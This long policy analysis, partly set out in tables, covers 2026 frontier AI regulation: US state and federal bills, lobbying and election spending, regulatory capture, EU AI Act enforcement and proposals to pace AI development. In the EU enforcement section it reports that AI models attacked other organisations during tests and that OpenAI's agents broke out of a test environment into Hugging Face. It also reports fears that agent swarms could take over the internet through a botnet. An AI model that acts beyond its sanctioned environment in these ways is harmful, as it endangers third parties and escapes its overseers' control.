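| Bill | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest fine | Enforcer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, no unreasonably risky release, yearly audit, incident reports in 72 hours | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Attorney general | Vetoed in 2024 |
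| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, report on each new model, incident reports in 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Safety protocol, no unreasonably risky release, incident reports in 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general | Replaced by amended version |
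| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Published framework, audit twice a year, incident reports in 15 days | $1 million a day | Federal government and state attorneys general | Discussion draft, core moved to the FRONTIER Act |
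| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Incident reports in 72 hours, and for larger companies a framework and yearly audit | $10 million a day for defying a stop order | Commerce Department | Under revision |

The fines are small compared with the rewards of leading the industry. Anthropic earns about $70 billion a year at its recent rate, or $1 million every eight minutes, so a single SB 53 fine would hardly affect a decision about a new model. Each day of defying a stop order under the FRONTIER Act would cost Anthropic about 5 per cent of its daily revenue. Obeying the order could cost more, because the company would have to withdraw a product. The stop power is therefore the strongest incentive in any of the six texts, but it would apply only in an emergency, and at other times developers would still gain from being first and biggest.

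Stop orders would also give one official power over the whole industry. A Secretary of Commerce could threaten a company that had displeased the president, or spare a friendly one. The bill guards against this with a deadline, a quick hearing and a requirement that the government prove its case. It also makes these orders the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. But the Secretary would appoint the official who runs the system day to day, without Senate confirmation, and the bill provides no money for staff.

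After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan announced on 19 November that the FRONTIER Act would set a minimum standard and no longer override stricter state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she is also adding disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps to build new models, and she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain, since the president can still veto them.

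### Money in Washington and in the midterms

OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. That was 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Federal disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so nobody can tell how much went to frontier bills. Nvidia, for example, also has a large interest in the rules on exporting chips to China.

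Much more money went into the midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and results for the two rival networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
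| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These totals rely partly on the groups' own numbers. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that an independent tracker counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

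Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive general election was about $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto money makes up most of the $250 million, so these results are a poor measure of the AI groups alone.

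The networks' most expensive direct fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating him may not have gained the industry a friendlier vote. The campaign against Bores also drew protests from OpenAI's employees, after which Brockman cancelled a further gift of $25 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

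Other results also fit badly with the idea that money buys policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Wiener, whose SB 1047 the industry had defeated, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First. But national politics also favoured Democrats, and both networks largely stayed out of the general election, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. The results therefore don't show whether either side's spending worked.

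Political money may have more influence after an election than during it. A bill needs a House majority, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so a company needs far fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one. Leading the Future can therefore lose most of its competitive races and still have enough allies to stop a bill.

### How companies influence rules

Election spending is only the visible part of influence. To learn about the rest, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry could capture American regulation. The experts worried mostly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put some goals far ahead of others. They named these channels most often:

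| Channel | How it works | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | They lobby and argue for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Their money and resources shape research | 10 |
| Information management | They control what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
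| Media capture | They shape press coverage | 7 |

These counts show what well-informed people believe, not how often each channel works. Seventeen interviews are too few to rank the channels confidently, and the study appeared before SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 passed. The list is still useful because lobbying reports would miss most of these channels. For example, a company that persuades officials to focus on bioweapons instead of market power may never need to lobby against an antitrust bill.

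In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can also use protective technology to weaken oversight. Encryption and artificially generated data may let a company claim that privacy law no longer applies to what it does. Safety tests and methods of training models to follow instructions may persuade regulators to rely on voluntary standards that the companies control.

SB 53 partly fits Yew and Judge's description. It mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, which the leading ones already did. But it also lets the state punish a company that ignores its own framework, which voluntary standards did not. Yew and Judge's argument is about how a safety practice can benefit a company. To show that companies adopted the practice for that reason, they would need evidence of intentions, and to show that it worked, they would need an example of a regulator who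 changed course because of it.

If companies dominate regulators through technical knowledge, the evidence they submit should show it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using public comments on 40 sets of federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments, removed duplicates, unusable files and comments shorter than two pages, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. They then compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

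Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, and the gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often.

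Commenters often cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. By Tran and colleagues' figures, universities' own work made up 40 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 16 per cent for businesses, although Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research.

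Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. This is fair for comments but does not extend much further. A company can give regulators extensive technical knowledge without citing anything, and an official may trust OpenAI's account of its own model more than any journal article. The study does not measure whether the evidence changed a rule. It covers federal agencies, whereas the main fights over frontier AI took place in legislatures and governors' offices, where letters and meetings matter more than formal comments. Businesses may cite little because they expect to persuade officials elsewhere.

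### Was this capture?

The suspicion of regulatory capture is strongest for the path from SB 1047 to SB 53. The industry fought SB 1047, a strict bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes much lighter duties. He had justified the veto by faulting SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and places most of its duties on companies with high revenue. A defender of Newsom could reply that a law that only requires disclosure does not need to identify the dangerous models as precisely as one that restricts their release.

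Newsom might have vetoed the bill even without lobbying, because he feared losing jobs or thought the science too immature. The industry was also divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and funded a campaign for stricter rules, while OpenAI's president funded one against them. Capture is still possible in a divided industry, because a law can serve one company at the expense of another. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one was less of a burden to Anthropic than to most of its rivals.

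Carpenter and Moss's test requires a shift in policy away from the public interest and proof that industry pushed for it. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 provide the strongest evidence in this history of an industry push, because Anthropic made specific requests in a public letter and Wiener changed the text to match. It is much harder to say whether the public lost. The amended bill did not let the state sue before a disaster, so the state could not punish a company that was merely careless. But Anthropic argued that detailed rules written before anyone understood the risks would make companies follow procedures instead of improving safety.

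Drafts and correspondence would help researchers distinguish capture from ordinary disagreement. They could compare a company's proposed wording with successive versions of a bill, and check whether an official changed position after meeting the company or after hearing an argument made openly. New York's amended act would be a good case to study because both the earlier and later texts exist, and the governor negotiated the changes. The case for capture would be strong if her office took its wording from company letters and could give no independent reason for the lower fines. A desire for consistency with California would be a more ordinary explanation.

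The academics who advised Newsom favoured transparency, which counts against regulatory capture, but it can be hard to establish that advisers are independent of the companies. One of the group's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and runs a start-up in which Andreessen Horowitz invested. This does not show that her advice was wrong or insincere, but agreement between experts and companies is weak evidence against capture unless the experts had no ties to the companies.

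A useful test of whether election money changes legislators' positions would compare similar legislators who did and did not receive support, before and after it was given. If those who received support moved towards the donors' position and the others did not, the money would be a plausible cause. Donalds is a single counterexample, and money given to legislators who already agreed with the donor would look more effective than it was.

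Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Counting how often officials discussed a company's arguments would therefore overestimate its influence. A better measure is how often the text changed in the company's favour, compared with how often it changed for others who requested changes.

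By that measure, the results for the FRONTIER Act are mixed so far. The July bill shortened the deadline for incident reports and added the stop power, but it dropped the protection for whistleblowers and cut the regular audits from two a year to one. In November, after an election in which more than half of voters told pollsters that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, Trahan gave up the provision the industry had wanted most, the ceiling on state laws. If the next version weakens the audits that NetChoice opposed, the record of who asked for the change and the reason Trahan gives for it will matter more than how much anyone spent.

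## The EU AI Act: what happened to a binding law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that legislators chose, whereas American laws on frontier AI mostly make developers publish safety plans they write themselves. The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. It is the most developed binding law on AI, so it is the hardest test for the claim that regulation does not change who holds power.

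The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The text then needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The original proposal regulated uses of AI, banning a few outright and placing strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or help the police. During the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions apply from different dates.

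### The rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb for which models count: those trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations that can produce language, or images or video from text. Their developers have four duties under *Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it:

- Keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
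- Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open licence escape the two documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". This means a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Under *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, developers of these models must also:

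- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

Computing power is a rough measure of danger, so the Act allows exceptions to the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

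*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $70 billion a year, Anthropic's recent rate, 3 per cent is $2.1 billion, or about eleven days of sales, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A company that put its chance of being fined at one in four would expect to lose less than three days of sales, which is little if it believes that a lead of a few months will decide the market. The Commission can also impose a stronger sanction by having a model restricted or withdrawn across the EU.

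### The negotiations of late 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) draws on internal documents and about a dozen interviews to show that American technology companies first lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the Act altogether. The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so it is not a neutral source, but its account of what the companies asked for rests partly on their own documents.

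The more effective resistance came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany feared that binding duties would stop their young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, from catching up with American rivals. Many members of the Parliament objected that without duties on the developer, a small company building a product on someone else's model would be responsible for flaws it could not see.

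The compromise of 8 December 2023 kept general-purpose models in the Act, with light duties for all of them and heavier ones for those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers could meet these duties by following a code of practice, which would be written later and contain most of the detail.

This episode only partly fits the theory of capture. The largest American companies and their small European competitors wanted similar things, and the governments may have sincerely believed they were defending competition. But protecting a challenger does not always weaken the leaders. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a small investment in Mistral and began offering Mistral's models through its own cloud.

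Lobbying totals are a better measure of how much industry lobbied than of what it achieved. Corporate Europe Observatory later counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The group and LobbyControl, a German organization with a similar outlook, put the technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. Companies declare these amounts themselves in a public register, and the totals cover lobbying on all digital laws, not only the AI Act.

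### Drafting the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies what a duty to "assess and mitigate" a risk leaves open, such as how many tests a developer should run and who should run them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

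The Code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

The second draft, of December 2024, required every developer of a systemic-risk model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third, of March 2025, moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights and democracy to an optional list. Members of the Parliament protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports. The final version partly reversed this change. Developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but only four risks always count as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

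Critics blame privileged access for the weakening. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting (Euronews, 2025). Euronews also reports that the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies special access in the final stage.

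This is better evidence of access than of capture. After Meta attacked the second draft, the third was weaker, but the experts also had hundreds of other comments that could explain the change. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some who praised the process as inclusive still saw the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge required as barriers. Even a fully open process would have favoured organisations with staff to read each draft. Chatham House nevertheless thinks the Code could help shape global rules for the most capable models.

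The four remaining risks also resemble those in the safety frameworks that leading developers had already published. The Code's commitments were therefore weakest on discrimination and democracy, where those developers had done the least.

Meta refused to sign the Code, which is some evidence that Meta had not captured it. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reports that Google and OpenAI were undecided a day after publication. Both later signed, along with Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds Meta, but refusing to sign is somewhat less convenient because a company then has to explain to the AI Office how it will comply instead. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

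### The Digital Omnibus

The Code arrived two months late, and by then companies were asking for the Act to be delayed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause, and Sweden's prime minister had already asked for one. The Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. In November it proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the package law and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

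| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2026 |

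The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the bodies writing the standards were "heavily skewed towards the tech industry", so companies could benefit from delays to standards that their own staff were helping to write. The report does not show that anyone was slow on purpose, however, and a developer cannot easily comply with a standard that does not exist.

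The Omnibus left frontier developers' duties unchanged but postponed those of employers, banks and police forces that use AI to judge people. The delay matters for concentrated coercive power because people judged by these systems must wait another 16 months for protections such as better records and human oversight. Legislators also softened companies' duty to train staff in AI, so that companies now only have to support such training.

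The Omnibus did, however, strengthen the AI Office. The Office alone now supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, as well as AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the Office's new powers over these systems, which include inspecting premises and making a company's commitments binding. The Office can also charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues.

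### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held private talks with developers and promised not to treat signatories as breaking the Code if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that such talks would remain its "first tool of choice".

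The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the private talks. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the Act reaches at least some of the foreign rivals that a purely American law could not.

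Although these requests are headed "Simple request for information", Article 101 allows a fine for a provider of a general-purpose model that doesn't comply or gives a misleading answer. By contrast, a company may decline to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative" and reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to be prepared.

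In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. Virkkunen, who is in charge of enforcement, made the race argument, saying that competition clearly created a danger that companies would release products they had not tested enough.

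The incidents exposed a gap in the Act, which does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act did not apply to the models involved. A Commission official told reporters that it does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

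Whether the AI Act covers models used only inside the company that built them matters for more than accidents. A developer may use its most powerful model for months to speed up research on the next one before any customer sees it, and its lead over competitors may grow during that time. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. It is uncertain whether this includes research use.

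By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine or a finding of a breach against any developer of a general-purpose model. Four months is a short time, since the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government opposed the Code, and no independent agency can take over a case the Commission chooses not to pursue. The Court of Justice can cancel or change the Commission's fines, so it guards better against excessive enforcement than weak enforcement.

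### What full enforcement would leave in place

The Act requires developers to test their models, report incidents, guard their servers and publish a summary of their training data. Even if every developer obeyed every rule, one of them could still own most of the world's computing power, buy its suppliers and earn most of the industry's profits. Reducing market power is not one of the Act's stated aims, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists as a working internal market, trustworthy AI, the protection of health, safety and rights, and innovation.

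Some provisions would still help a little. A company that knows a model's limits can compare suppliers more easily, and an author who can see what a developer trained on is better placed to demand payment.

EU law deals with dominance through competition law, which punishes abuse case by case, and the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms connect businesses with customers. The Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, it has a market value of at least €75 billion and a platform with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not, for example, rank their own services above those of rivals or combine people's data across services without consent. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches. In April 2025 the Commission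 fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under this law.

These duties reduce what a company gains from being large, which the AI Act is not designed to do. But the Digital Markets Act covers a fixed list of services, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The list does not mention general-purpose models, so a chatbot is covered only if it fits one of the existing categories. Cloud computing may be the more important way to reach frontier developers, because they depend on it. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gateways.

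### Who bears the cost of compliance

Critics of the AI Act go further and argue that it strengthens the largest companies. Testing and documentation cost about the same regardless of a company's revenue. If the duties for a systemic-risk model cost €10 million a year, they would take up 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company with €50 billion in sales and 5 per cent at one with €200 million.

The thresholds address much of this criticism. Most small companies build on other people's models, and the Commission treats a company that adapts a model as its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the changes would have to use more than 2 × 10^25, far more than a start-up could afford. The Omnibus also extended lower maximum fines to "small mid-caps", a class just above small and medium-sized firms, and gave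 them priority access to the AI Office's planned programme for supervised trials.

Most of this relief applies to AI systems, not frontier models, so it does little for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Such a company takes on the systemic-risk duties as soon as one of its models crosses the threshold, however small its sales. Small model developers also get no reduced rate on fines. A company with sales of €20 million faces the same €15 million maximum fine as one with sales of €500 million, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

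The high-risk rules give established products their clearest advantage. A system already on the market when the duties begin can generally still be sold without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 would be exempt, while a rival's similar tool launched in January 2028 would have to comply. By moving the deadline, the Omnibus gave companies 16 more months to bring products to market under the exemption. Yandle's account of bootleggers is a reason to look for this kind of exemption, although legislators often spare existing products simply because recalling them would be expensive.

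## The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier, and the charge that they build a cartel

The EU's AI Act does not limit how fast a developer can train its next model. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for such limits, which would answer the objection from race dynamics if they bound every developer. Critics replied that competitors who agree to slow down together are a cartel, a group of firms that limit output or fix prices instead of competing.

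### From an employees' appeal to five principles

By late July 2026, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies had signed an appeal called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if necessary. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the hard part of a slowdown was the mechanism. He wanted one that would neither let the largest developers use regulation to close the market nor look like collusion, according to the news site Inc. Russia (2026).

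On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

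His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

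Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei did not propose halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study how models misbehave.

Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he added on 14 September that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a law. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported a slowdown as long as a handful of entities did not control the mechanism. President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax".

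Two weeks later Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported on 29 September in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It therefore resembles the White House commitments of 2023, except that it adds an auditor.

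Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from promises to legislation on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it. They publish serious incidents.
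- **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or a third party that it authorises, tests the models. The authorities can block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic granted voluntarily becomes compulsory.
- **A waiting period.** A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
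- **Safety standards that rise with ability.** The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities.

Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obeyed every rule.

Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set threshold. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better.

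The threat of retaliation in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires rivals to see who is pulling ahead, and a common measure would help them do so. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and omit gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's numbers. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits, whereas Amodei would give that job to the state.

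### What the delays cost

The companies could point to delays they had already accepted.

| Company | What it held back | How long | Cost, by the company's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June 2026 | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for models meant for release | Two weeks in August | None given |
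| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September | "A real competitive cost" |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | "Very substantial" |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Described as an experiment |

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. It used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

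A six-week delay is a large sacrifice if Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, since it would use up half of a three-month lead. But outsiders cannot check the figure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it was delaying the training by more than a month. The filing makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk, but it also means the November announcement was only partly new.

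Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds were buying the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of how shareholders viewed the delay.

Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This fits the race objection to one company holding back alone, although Google may have made safety decisions it did not announce.

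The proposed 90-day wait would slow a leading company more than the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. With no wait, the company does the equivalent of 12 months' work at the old speed in each cycle. With a 90-day wait, it works at the old speed for three months and at double speed for three, which gives nine months' work, a quarter less. A 14-day wait reduces the work by only about 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and research that counts as safety work would continue during the wait, but the example shows why 14 days is a mild test of the idea.

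### The case that pacing builds a cartel

Cartels are hard to hold together because every member gains by cheating. They need a common limit, a way to catch cheats, a punishment, and a barrier that keeps outsiders from undercutting them. Under the pacing proposals, the waiting period would be the limit, evaluators would catch cheats, and blocking a model would be the punishment. Any enforceable safety rule for a whole industry also needs these three features, so the cartel charge depends mostly on whether the proposals create a barrier to outsiders and on who profits during the wait.

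Suppose three laboratories each spend $20 billion a year on training and have equal shares of the customers. If one cuts its training spending by a quarter, it saves $5 billion but loses customers to the others. If all three do so, each saves $5 billion and keeps its share, while customers wait longer for better models. A joint slowdown can therefore be profitable even if it prevents no disaster.

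Critics on the right press this point hardest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the rules would burden young companies and benefit Anthropic and other established ones. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears "conveniently" crush his competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, thinks the established companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Antimonopoly writers on the left make a similar criticism. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they accept that safety talks could take place under a suitable structure.

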